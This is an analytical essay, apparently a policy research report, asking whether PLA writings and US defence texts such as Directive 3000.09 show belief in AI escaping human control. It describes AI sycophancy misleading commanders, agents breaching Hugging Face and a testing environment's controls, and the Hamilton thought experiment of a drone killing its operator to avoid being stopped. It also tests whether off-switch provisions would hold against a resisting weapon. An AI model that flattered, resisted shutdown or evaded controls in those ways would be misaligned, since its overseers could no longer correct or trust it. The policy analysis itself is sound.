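The statement was useful against the United States, so the ministry could have issued it whether it took the danger of AI escape seriously or thought the idea absurd. The PLA had also used an alarming image to rebuke Americans in February 2025, when one of its official social media accounts attacked Google for loosening its limits on military AI and, as Wang and colleagues recount, cautioned the United States against "opening Pandora's box".

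Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, call Beijing's criticism hypocritical because PLA commentators were presenting AI as a core enabler of military operations at the same time. The charge is partly fair, but Jiang condemned unrestricted use, and the same commentators also called for human supervision, so the two positions are compatible. Even if Beijing was being hypocritical about the danger, it could still have believed the danger was real.

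Jiang's remark shows that an official spokesman can publicly mention a war between humans and machines. So when Chinese military authors say nothing about AI escape, it is not because the subject is completely forbidden.

### AI that flatters commanders

On June 9, 2026, *PLA Daily* published an article warning about a different failure, AI sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is plainly false. Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that the article attributed the problem to training methods and user feedback. People tend to reward answers they like, so a model can learn to please them.

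Suppose a commander who already expects an attack from the north asks a flattering model for an assessment. The model would emphasize the evidence for a northern attack and leave out the rest, and the commander would take this as independent confirmation. According to Liu, the newspaper called this tendency to flatter a "severe threat" that could lead to tactical and strategic miscalculation.

Sputnik Arabic's *الجيش الصيني يحذر من خطر كارثي للذكاء الاصطناعي في العمليات العسكرية* (2026), which relays a report in the *South China Morning Post*, lists the proposed remedies. Engineers would improve the algorithms, and the PLA would train its people to question the models' outputs. For sensitive tasks, a system would have to state its assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion and the alternatives. Humans would review the result, and different models would check one another.

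These remedies would largely remove the danger, so the article expresses a fear of malfunctions that commanders make worse by deferring to the machine. A sycophantic model agrees too readily, which makes it almost the reverse of the one Rong and Hu asked about. Still, a model that misreports facts to win approval is already misleading its operators. Someone worried about AI escape could ask whether a more capable model would hide its mistakes, or its plans, for a similar reason. Neither Liu nor Sputnik Arabic reports that the newspaper asked this.

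Other PLA commentators fear the opposite, that commanders will trust AI too little. Morris and colleagues describe warnings of a "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or a lack of transparency destroy trust in AI-assisted decisions and weaken the authority of the command that relies on them. Both fears concern AI as an adviser whose advice may be bad.

### Reactions to the agents that broke into Hugging Face

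The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents gave PLA authors an obvious occasion to write about 失控 (loss of control). Chinese media used the word within weeks. *美国发生AI失控事故 OpenAI自家AI入侵Hugging Face* (2026), whose title announces an AI loss-of-control accident in America, appeared on the military channel of a commercial portal, so its headline is no evidence of what the PLA thinks. *Who's watching the machines?* (2026), in the civilian state weekly *Beijing Review*, called the rise of autonomous agents the most worrying development.

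English-language coverage does not appear to include any PLA reaction. This is weak evidence that PLA officers have said nothing, because they would comment in Chinese first and foreign journalists might not notice.

Civilian officials and executives did respond to the wider alarm, and several treated the danger as American. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that advanced American models could threaten China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). If PLA officers share Xu's doubt, they may regard AI escape as possible but not yet their problem. That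 position became harder to defend in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a British testing environment.

### The commander's final authority

*PLA Daily* contributors' most common claim about control, by far, is that the commander keeps it. Lim searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for phrases such as "the commander decides". Contributors asserted a human's final authority over AI-enabled operations in 45 articles in 2018 and in 153 in 2025.

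Most of this growth comes from the newspaper's increased interest in AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share asserting the commander's authority rose only from about 5 per cent to about 6. The keyword count shows that the editors kept printing the doctrine as their enthusiasm for AI increased, but it can't show how much an author meant by the phrase.

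The doctrine, like the Maoist teaching behind it, is a rule about who *should* decide. Contributors usually justify it by arguing that only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war. That argument would hold just as well if the machine obeyed every order, so the doctrine doesn't depend on believing that AI could escape human control.

The doctrine that commanders have final authority may, however, discourage people from thinking about whether a machine could take that authority away, because an officer who asks may seem to be questioning the doctrine. Rong and Hu asked anyway, but in an article that also reaffirmed the need for human control.

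### The Party's command of the army

Metcalf traced the demands for human control to the Party's insistence on commanding the army, but military authors seldom argue in those terms. In Lim's collection, operational arguments for human command outnumber arguments based on Party control by well over 20 to one. He cautions that the two overlap in the PLA, where an argument made in professional language can still serve a political purpose. Wang and colleagues found no journal article devoted to making military AI "politically reliable", although civilian agencies were regulating AI output, including output about the PLA. They suggest that the PLA may take political reliability for granted.

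The same concern with command could make AI escape hard to discuss, because writing that the PLA's AI may stop obeying implies that the Party may lose command of part of its army. Lim found a comparable gap in *PLA Daily*'s coverage of data. The newspaper discusses bad training data constantly and false reporting often, but in roughly 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control, he found none that connects officers' political incentive to misreport with the quality of the data that military AI would learn from. He can't say whether nobody has noticed the connection or nobody is allowed to print it, and he takes the silence as evidence only of what the institution permits itself to state.

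The same care is needed with AI escape. Jiang's *Terminator* remark was about American conduct, and Rong and Hu wrote about an AGI without specifying whose it was. The June 2026 warning did concern the PLA's own systems, but the problem it described was sycophancy. None of these texts describes a *Chinese* military AI escaping the PLA's control. Either political caution or disbelief that this could happen would explain the omission.

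### Authors who welcome machines that learn

Some officers treat the features that worry AI safety researchers as advantages. Zeng Haiqing, a major general in the Henan Provincial Military District, writes that intelligent combat systems can "see, understand, learn, and think", which shortens the time a force needs to observe and act. Sun (2026), a major general and researcher at the Academy of Military Science, credits AI with speeding up the development of new combat forces and making them more effective. Even Rong and Hu cite AGI's "continuous evolution" as a reason to prioritise it, several paragraphs before they ask whether anyone could control it.

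This enthusiasm is easier to explain if the writers don't expect AI to escape human control. Zeng seems to see a machine's ability to learn as one more thing the commander can use. But people also pursue technologies they fear when they expect a rival to get there first. Ye gives that reason in the afterword, arguing that nobody can halt technological development and that those who see where it is going will be better placed to win. The enthusiasm has also carried little risk so far. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up decisions or let machines work together, and no evidence of systems in use.

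### What China's civilian regulator says outright

Chinese officials outside the military have described AI escape with far less hedging. Framework 2.0's scenario of an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for control was already in the first version, published in September 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to The Straits Times, that version also included the possibility of AI becoming self-aware and seeking power. The 2025 version added the sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the regulator's website used the phrase "AI breaking loose" and described the principle as a guard against threats to human survival. A third version, published in September 2026, included a warning about a self-accelerating trend in AI that could exceed human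 control, according to The Korea Times.

The military texts have adopted very little of this language. The title of the ministry's March 2026 statement includes 防止失控 ("prevent loss of control"), which closely resembles the 2025 principle. In the body of the statement, Jiang does not mention self-replication or an AI that gathers resources or seeks power. Rong and Hu, writing four months after the first framework, cite Hinton and Harari on the danger and never mention the regulator.

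Ignorance can't explain the difference, because the four specialists at the Academy of Military Science had already listed a self-evolving superintelligence among the risks of military AI in 2019, five years before the first framework. RAND's third explanation, a division of labour, fits better. The regulator deals with the companies that build the most capable models, and its May 2026 guidelines require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Military authors are concerned with weapons and headquarters, and if they regard AI escape as the regulator's business, their silence is weak evidence of whether they believe in it, though it does suggest that they don't expect it to begin in a weapon.

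Xi Jinping may have made it harder for PLA authors to leave the subject to civilians. In July 2026 he told a civilian conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". He also chairs the Central Military Commission, so PLA authors have good reason to repeat his words. Repetition alone would not show what they believe. An article in a military journal that explained what a Chinese system might do to avoid human control would be stronger evidence.

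## Reading US Directive 3000.09

Unlike Rong and Hu's work, Directive 3000.09 had to tell engineers what to build, testers what to check and commanders what they may use. It contains hardly any opinions about AI, so readers have to infer officials' fears from the precautions it orders.

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012. The Department of Defense amended it in May 2017 and replaced it in January 2023. Writing in *Noteworthy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the replacement the first major update since 2012. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new version, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The two descriptions are compatible because the document grew from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense found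 no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons in the added pages.

### Failures and unintended engagements

Directive 3000.09 is meant to prevent unintended engagements, which it defines by what commanders and operators meant to attack. A weapon that hits the right target can still cause an unintended engagement if the damage around it goes far beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. If a commander deliberately ordered an attack on civilians, that would be a war crime, but the weapon would have done what its user intended.

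Unintended engagements result from failures. The glossary of the 2023 version defines a failure as a case where a weapon loses or seems to lose an intended function, or can't perform as designed. The listed causes include human error, poor interaction between operator and machine, malfunctions, coding errors and weak communications. Others come from the enemy, such as cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, false signals and decoys. The last cause listed is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

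All of these are causes of weapon failure, and none involves a machine pursuing a course of its own. The 2012 list, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, opens with the same causes in nearly the same words, although machine learning had advanced enormously by 2023.

However, the list is explicitly incomplete. A drone that disabled its own recall mechanism would not be performing as intended, so the Pentagon could treat it as a failure without amending the directive. The definition is broad enough to cover AI escape, but that doesn't show that anyone had escape in mind when writing it.

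The glossary also defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The drafters were thinking of failure as a rate. A general can decide that one stray missile in ten thousand is tolerable in a war. Someone who thought a failure might be irreversible could still accept a very small chance of it, but would probably want to discuss that failure separately from stray missiles.

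The directive applies only to weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms, mines, cyberspace capabilities and, in an item added in 2023, autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore probably does not cover an AI agent that drafts a plan of attack, and it certainly does not cover one that breaks into computer networks. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to the Pentagon, the directive would not have governed them. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies covered cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to this directive.

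### No ban, and no required human in the loop

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to control them, although journalists have often reported that it does. The directive's text alone shows that it is not a ban, because it defines autonomous weapon systems, names the officials who may approve them and exempts some of them from that approval.

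The second error probably comes from misreading the directive's best-known clause as a requirement that somebody approve each shot. The clause requires designers to make it possible for the people in charge of a weapon to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise that judgment well before the weapon picks its target. Suppose a commander checks that a stretch of sea is free of civilian shipping and sends a drone to attack any enemy warship it finds there in the next two hours. The commander has judged when, where and why to use force, even though the drone selects the ship.

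The word "appropriate" leaves open how much human judgment is enough. In a 2018 white paper quoted in the primer, the US government called it "a flexible term" and said that no single level of human judgment could suit every weapon and situation. The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop".

Pentagon officials have sometimes encouraged the misreading. When Bloomberg asked about a revision of targeting doctrine in 2026, one official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This may accurately describe what American forces do, but the directive doesn't require it.

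The directive allows weapons to choose targets without a person, which is mild evidence that officials expect a properly tested weapon to stay within its limits. The evidence is mild because people may also accept a risk they take seriously if they fear falling behind. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have said competitors might compel the United States to build such weapons.

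### Limits on time and place

An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within a timeframe and geographic area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". For example, a commander might send a drone to destroy radars in one valley within forty minutes. If it finds none in that time, it should stop or get further instructions from its operator. The 2012 version limited only the time. The 2023 version added the area and other operational constraints.

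This clause requires the weapon to stop itself. That makes sense if the drafters were worried about ordinary failures, because an operator may be unable to reach a drone whose radio the enemy is jamming. It would be a strange precaution against AI escape, since it would rely on the machine to restrain itself. The clause is the clearest sign in the directive that its drafters were picturing machines that can fail but that obey their instructions.

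The requirements for stopping a weapon also vary by type. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must give trained operators feedback on its status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. An *operator-supervised* weapon must, by definition, also let operators intervene and end an attack, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", before the damage becomes unacceptable. So the Department of Defense did consider the need to stop a weapon that has malfunctioned. But an autonomous weapon need not be operator-supervised, and a deactivation procedure that works on the launcher may be no help once the missile is in the air.

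The 2012 version separately required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be designed not to start choosing their own targets if the radio link failed. The 2023 version lacks this rule, but the change is small in practice. It exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if the weapon has no autonomous mode, so a drone built to choose new targets when its link fails needs the approval of senior officials under both versions.

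### What the testers look for

The directive requires two kinds of checks before a weapon enters service. Verification and validation establish whether the system meets its specification and whether that specification suits the job. Testing and evaluation then put the system in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt to it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* claims that the directive doesn't cover the use of AI or specific testing protocols for it. This fits the 2012 policy clauses, which never mention AI, but overstates the gap in the current 2023 text. That text lacks detailed protocols, but it requires tests to confirm that a weapon's AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data.

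Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". The 2012 version of the directive attributed such behaviour to the effects of complex surroundings on the system. The later version omits this explanation, probably to save words, and the phrase alone could suggest machines developing aims nobody gave them. Both versions prescribe more testing, a remedy much better suited to malfunction than to AI escape.

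Before a weapon is fielded, tests must show that people can reprogram it quickly enough to correct "unintended system behaviors" discovered later. This is one of the better thought-out requirements in the 2023 directive, because nobody has to foresee the fault. But correcting the fault depends on the weapon accepting the new program, and the testing rules cover only adversaries outside the weapon.

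The 2012 directive required measures to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires measures that provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The change shows that the later drafters were less sure of what testing can achieve. This is a sensible concession about complicated software, and explaining it doesn't require a belief in AI escape.

### Which weapons need senior approval

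Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before the weapons reach the troops. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within limits, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

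Four kinds of weapon skip these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking objects such as incoming missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels in the same way, an exemption added in 2023
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

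The exemptions depend on what a weapon may attack, for what purpose, and whether somebody is supervising it, not on how intelligent it is. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that the directive's definitions rest on the operator's role rather than on technical sophistication. A ship's gun with very advanced AI could skip the review if a sailor supervised it and it fired only at missiles, while a much simpler drone that hunted enemy vehicles unsupervised would need approval twice. This is a reasonable way to sort weapons for someone worried about mistaken killings, but someone worried about AI escape would have sorted them at least partly by capability.

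The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause lacks this exception, but a separate clause still requires legal reviews of every such weapon the department acquires.

It is hard to learn how the reviews work in practice. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. The public would not know if reviewers had asked whether a system might resist deactivation.

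### "Loss of control" in 2012 and its disappearance

The 2012 directive uses the phrase "loss of control of the system" eleven times between its opening and its glossary, and the 2023 directive never uses it. Three of the eleven continue with "to unauthorized parties", so they refer to enemy takeover, while the other eight end at "system". A reader looking for evidence that the Pentagon believed AI could escape control might be tempted to cite those eight, and might then conclude from the 2023 text that it had stopped worrying.

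The short form looks like an abbreviation, because the enclosure on testing uses it in a sentence that refers the reader back to a policy clause containing the long form. The 2023 revision also supports this reading. The 2012 rules on senior review called for test plans that matched the consequences of an unintended engagement or "loss of control of the system". The corresponding rule now refers to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", and elsewhere the revisers wrote "failures".

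The revisers were not the original drafters, so they may have narrowed a phrase that some of the drafters understood more broadly. But Horowitz said one aim of the update was to clarify the language, and the clarified phrase refers to a human intruder.

The 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon also drops the word "human", referring to intervention by "an operator" where the 2012 definition had "a human operator". This is not evidence that the Pentagon was making room for machines to supervise other machines, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system". Critics had more substantial objections to the revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and agreed that it did not radically change the policy.

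### The "governable" principle

The most important addition in 2023 is the requirement that any AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon be consistent with the ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense adopted in February 2020. The first four principles require the department to use AI responsibly, minimize unintended bias, make AI traceable enough for the relevant staff to understand, and show by testing that it is reliable. The fifth principle is that AI should be "governable". The department must design AI to fulfil its intended functions, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

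This comes closer to addressing AI escape than anything else in the directive. It covers behaviour after deployment, whatever its cause, and goes beyond the interface rules by requiring that deactivation be possible. An official who feared that AI might escape human control could have written it.

An official who feared nothing worse than a malfunctioning drone could also have written this principle. It requires an off-switch but does not suggest that a system might try to keep people from using it. The wording also leaves unclear whether a person or an automatic mechanism should deactivate the system, which would matter a great deal if the system might resist.

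The department has been slow to implement these principles. The directive relies on a plan for responsible AI, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible had filled three of its ten posts. The auditors also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects, some at an early stage. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. People who don't monitor a system will be late in deactivating it, whatever the reason for its behaviour. This neglect suggests that governability has not been a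 high priority, though large organizations also neglect dangers they believe are real.

### Would any clause work against a weapon that resists?

The table applies the off-switch test to the main provisions of the 2023 text. The last column covers a hypothetical weapon that tries to stop people from correcting it.

| Provision | Danger it addresses | Who or what acts | Would it work against a weapon that resists? |
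|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on time and area | An attack that goes on too long or spreads | The weapon | No |
| Deactivation procedures | A fault the operator notices | The operator | Only if the weapon can't interfere with the switch |
| Anti-tamper devices and cybersecurity | Enemy takeover | Engineers, in advance | Perhaps by accident, if they also stop the weapon from altering itself |
| Tests for emergent behaviour | Malfunction in unfamiliar conditions | Testers | Only if it resists during the tests |
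| Rapid reprogramming | Faults discovered after fielding | Engineers | No, unless they can force the new program on it |
| Senior review | Unsafe or unlawful designs | Three senior officials | Only if they think to ask |
| "Governable" principle | Unintended behaviour from any cause | Not specified | Only if deactivation doesn't depend on the weapon's cooperation |

A few of these precautions might help against AI escape, but as far as the wording shows, none was written for that purpose. The only causes the directive names are error, chance or an enemy, and the "governable" principle doesn't name any.

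The directive's omission of AI escape doesn't show that the Pentagon disbelieves in it. A policy on weapons has to deal with the weapons people are building, and the drones and missiles of 2012 or 2023 were not going to outwit their operators. Officials who feared escape would have expected it from general AI agents on computer networks, and the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that aren't weapons. They would have put their precautions in another document, perhaps a classified one. They might also have left the subject out because nobody knew how to test for it.

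Still, drafters can include a remote danger if they care about it, and this one would have taken a single sentence, such as "Systems will be designed so that they do not act to prevent or delay their own deactivation." The Pentagon included supply-chain infiltration, and in 2023 it was revising the text partly to account for advances in AI. But the omission is only weak evidence of what officials believe, because the sentence would probably have been missing even if many of them privately believed in AI escape. The directive is good evidence of how the Pentagon thinks *weapons* go wrong, but it reveals little about what the Pentagon thinks of AI in general.

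### What Memorandum 11 means by control

Narrow scope is a weaker excuse for National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026. The memorandum covers AI throughout defence and intelligence, including software unconnected to weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a turn from cautious governance to rapid adoption. The memorandum also contains more explicit language about control than Directive 3000.09 does.

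Under the memorandum, agencies must make sure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as being able to watch a system's operation and results, and to "take corrective action as needed". This definition restates the governable principle and, like that principle, is consistent with either fear.

Steerability means being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives it has been given. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritize research on steerability and controllability. People who worry about AI escape often worry that a system's objectives may differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. But an agency also needs steerability to make a commercial chatbot behave like an intelligence analyst, and the memorandum encourages agencies to adapt commercial models in this way.

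The memorandum ordering the revision of Directive 3000.09 contains a similarly ambiguous phrase. The update should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". A system would fail to do so if it pursued its own course, but also if it refused an officer's order because the company that made it had trained it to refuse. The second reading fits the rest of the memorandum better. Its most specific provision on switching AI off requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system on which American forces depend. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may have sharpened this concern.

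The definition of "AI incident response" supports this reading. It covers intentional or unintentional loss of performance or data, "including technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks", which are the same two kinds of failure the directive addresses in weapons. The word "including" again leaves room for other causes, and the memorandum is to have a classified annex, so the public text may not cover everything officials feared. Still, its omission of AI escape is slightly stronger evidence against belief in escape than the directive's, because the subject would have fit in a document about AI of every sort.

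### Objections in Congress

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine combat veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum appeared. Gallego (2026) objected that a rapid rewrite might weaken the safeguards and asked for answers to six questions by June 26. He wanted to know how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, protect civilians in host countries and guard against enemy manipulation.

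Gallego's most unusual fear was that an adversary could have a motive to cause an accident by tampering with a hastily fielded weapon, since allies might respond by restricting American bases or overflights. This is enemy takeover with a diplomatic aim. The rest of the letter concerns malfunction or the harm it would do. Gallego went beyond the directive's scope by asking about AI that only recommends targets, but he did not ask whether any system might resist correction. A senator who wants replies from the Pentagon is likely to stick to familiar dangers, and in any case the letter expresses his view, not the defence establishment's.

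Congress has so far legislated mainly to keep itself informed. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and the 2026 act requires notice of waivers. None of these provisions limits what a weapon may do. In its March 2026 primer, the Congressional Research Service listed restrictions on using such weapons without human involvement as a question Congress might consider. A statute would make a lasting difference, since the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive under this or any future administration.

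### The missing revision

The 90-day deadline, counted from June 5, passed on September 3, 2026, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a text and told only the committees. Either way, no new control language is available to compare with that of 2023.

The update has to be consistent with the memorandum's policy on AI, so it may well include the words "controllable" and "steerable", neither of which occurs in the 2023 directive. Their inclusion would show that the drafters had followed the President's instructions, not that the Pentagon had become more worried about AI.

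Outside experts have mostly argued about definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security recommends updating the existing definitions without overhauling them. The CSIS proposal would extend the directive's testing and review rules to some of the AI agents it now excludes. It would then be harder to explain silence about AI escape by saying that the subject belongs elsewhere.

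Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to field more of these weapons. Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) reports that a planned headquarters for drone and robotic warfare is due to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. Unless a revision takes effect before then, the 2023 rules will govern the autonomous weapons it uses.

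## Reading other US military texts for belief in AI escape

Belief in AI escape is more likely to appear in American military texts about AGI, AI agents or machines that turn on their operators than in a directive on weapons. Two widely reported examples seem to contradict each other. In 2017 scientists advising the Pentagon dismissed talk of an existential threat from AI, and in 2023 an Air Force colonel described a drone that killed its operator to continue its mission. Press reports made both sound more official and definite than they were.

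### The JASON report of 2017

The Defense Department sponsored JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* and received it in January 2017. JASON is a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, mostly on sensitive matters. The title of Motherboard's article, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, implies that the group had largely settled whether AI threatens humanity.

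JASON's report called the supposed threats "uninformed" at best, but it was describing the majority opinion among computer scientists. *Scientists advising the US military say fears of an AI existential threat*, in The Verge Today, quotes the sentence, which begins "To most computer scientists". JASON plainly agreed with that opinion. It argued that the dire predictions came from AGI research, a small area with more publicity than success, and did not match the directions in which AI was advancing fastest.

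JASON also argued that the word "autonomy" has two meanings. One is freedom of will or action, which humans have and an AGI would have. The other is the ability to follow a possibly complicated set of rules in response to sensor readings, which is closer to "automatic". JASON wrote that existing weapons had autonomy only in the second sense and were "not even a small step" towards the first, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (2017). JASON added that the Pentagon might be confusing the public by speaking of "autonomous weapons".

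JASON dismissed AI escape but still distrusted AI weapons in the same report. It described neural networks as "almost unknowably intricate" and said they fail in ways that people have little intuition about. It doubted that engineers could verify such software with their existing methods, and it thought this might keep the Pentagon from using AI in lethal systems. It therefore recommended building up a discipline of AI engineering, and it said the department's spending on AGI "should be modest". The report clearly shows that people can call AI unpredictable without expecting it to escape.

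The JASON report is weak evidence of what the Pentagon believed. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who first reported on it, told Motherboard that JASON's reports are "purely advisory", though often influential. A Pentagon spokesperson said that officials considered them carefully alongside internal assessments, which outsiders can't read. JASON heard only unclassified briefings, mostly from academics, and none covered the Pentagon's own development programmes.

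The JASON report is weaker still as evidence of what the Pentagon believes now. Its first argument depended on the state of research in 2017, when AGI was "not currently a rapidly advancing area". General-purpose models have since become the fastest-advancing part of AI. JASON also expected human-like AI to be at most a small part of what mattered to the Pentagon. But by September 2026, up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

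The second argument was already flawed in 2017. JASON treated the ability to set independent goals as the worrying kind of autonomy. But a system like the one in the colonel's story can resist correction without setting its own goals, because a shutdown can interfere with an objective that people gave it.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's account of his talk, reproduced in The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was*, described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone had to find anti-aircraft missile sites and earned points for each one it destroyed. A human operator had the final say on each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone missed out on points, so it killed the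 operator. After the trainers deducted points for that, the drone destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to call off attacks.

By the off-switch test, this would count as AI escape on a small scale. The drone gets rid of the person who can stop it, and when its trainers correct that behaviour, it finds another way to avoid being stopped. Its only goal is the one its trainers gave it.

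But no such test took place. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponized AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, also denied that the test had happened. The War Zone reasonably pointed out that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure virtual test at a base in Florida, but Hamilton was in a position to know, and he had withdrawn the story himself.

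The details gave some reason for doubt from the start. A drone that needed human permission to attack had apparently attacked a human without it. The War Zone asked whether the software could rewrite its own limits, and why the designers had deducted points for attacks on friendly forces instead of blocking them altogether. Engineers running a test would have had to settle these questions, but someone inventing an example to illustrate a danger could leave them open.

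The story became false evidence in several steps. Someone outside the military made up an example, and Hamilton retold it as something "we" had done. The society printed his version in its summary of the conference, and a screenshot of the summary then spread online, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*. The society added a correction on June 2, but PolitiFact still had to address a video that presented the test as real. An analyst who found only the early reports could cite them as proof that the US Air Force had watched an AI escape, and reasonably conclude that the Air Force believed in the danger.

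Hamilton's correction is better evidence of belief than his anecdote. He said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realize that this was "a plausible outcome". So the officer in charge of testing the Air Force's AI thought that a drone might attack its operator to keep pursuing its objective. This was one officer's opinion about what could happen, and it came at least in part from outside the Air Force. The Air Force did not adopt it, and Stefanek said that Hamilton's comments had been taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal.

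Even Hamilton seems to have worried at least as much about weapon failure as about AI escape. In the same talk he warned against relying too much on AI because it is easy to trick, and in a 2022 interview he called it "very brittle".

A much more senior officer, General Paul Selva, had raised a related question in 2016, when he was Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He spoke of a "Terminator Conundrum" that would arise once AI controlled a machine able to kill, and wondered how people would know what was in the vehicle's mind, "presuming for the moment" that anybody could create a vehicle with a mind. Like Rong and Hu, he left his question unanswered. He mentioned ethics and the laws of war but did not say that the vehicle might resist its crew, so his remark expresses neither fear.

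### What Congress ordered on AGI

The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, addresses AGI by name. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the committee, and its other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. It must meet at least every three months.

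The committee has six tasks. It must write a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that now exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, study how general-purpose AI would affect the department's networks and commanders, and develop a strategy for overseeing such AI. It must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and work out how to defend against their use of it.

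As part of the oversight strategy, the committee must assess how AI may affect commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" by technical, policy or other means. This task refers to "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence", which could mean a chatbot that helps to write orders, while the tasks on forecasting and adversaries refer to "artificial general intelligence". Congress therefore did not clearly order a plan for overriding AGI, though a reader who knew only the committee's purpose might report that it had. The act defines neither term, so this section of American law has much the same ambiguity as the Chinese 通用人工智能.

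The override clause fails the off-switch test for belief in AI escape because it does not describe a system that prevents people from overriding it. Commanders could also lose the ability to override AI because they lack time, training or authority. Still, the clause calls for assessing that ability rather than assuming it. Together, the clause and the forecasts of AGI would let the committee discuss AI escape if its members wanted to.

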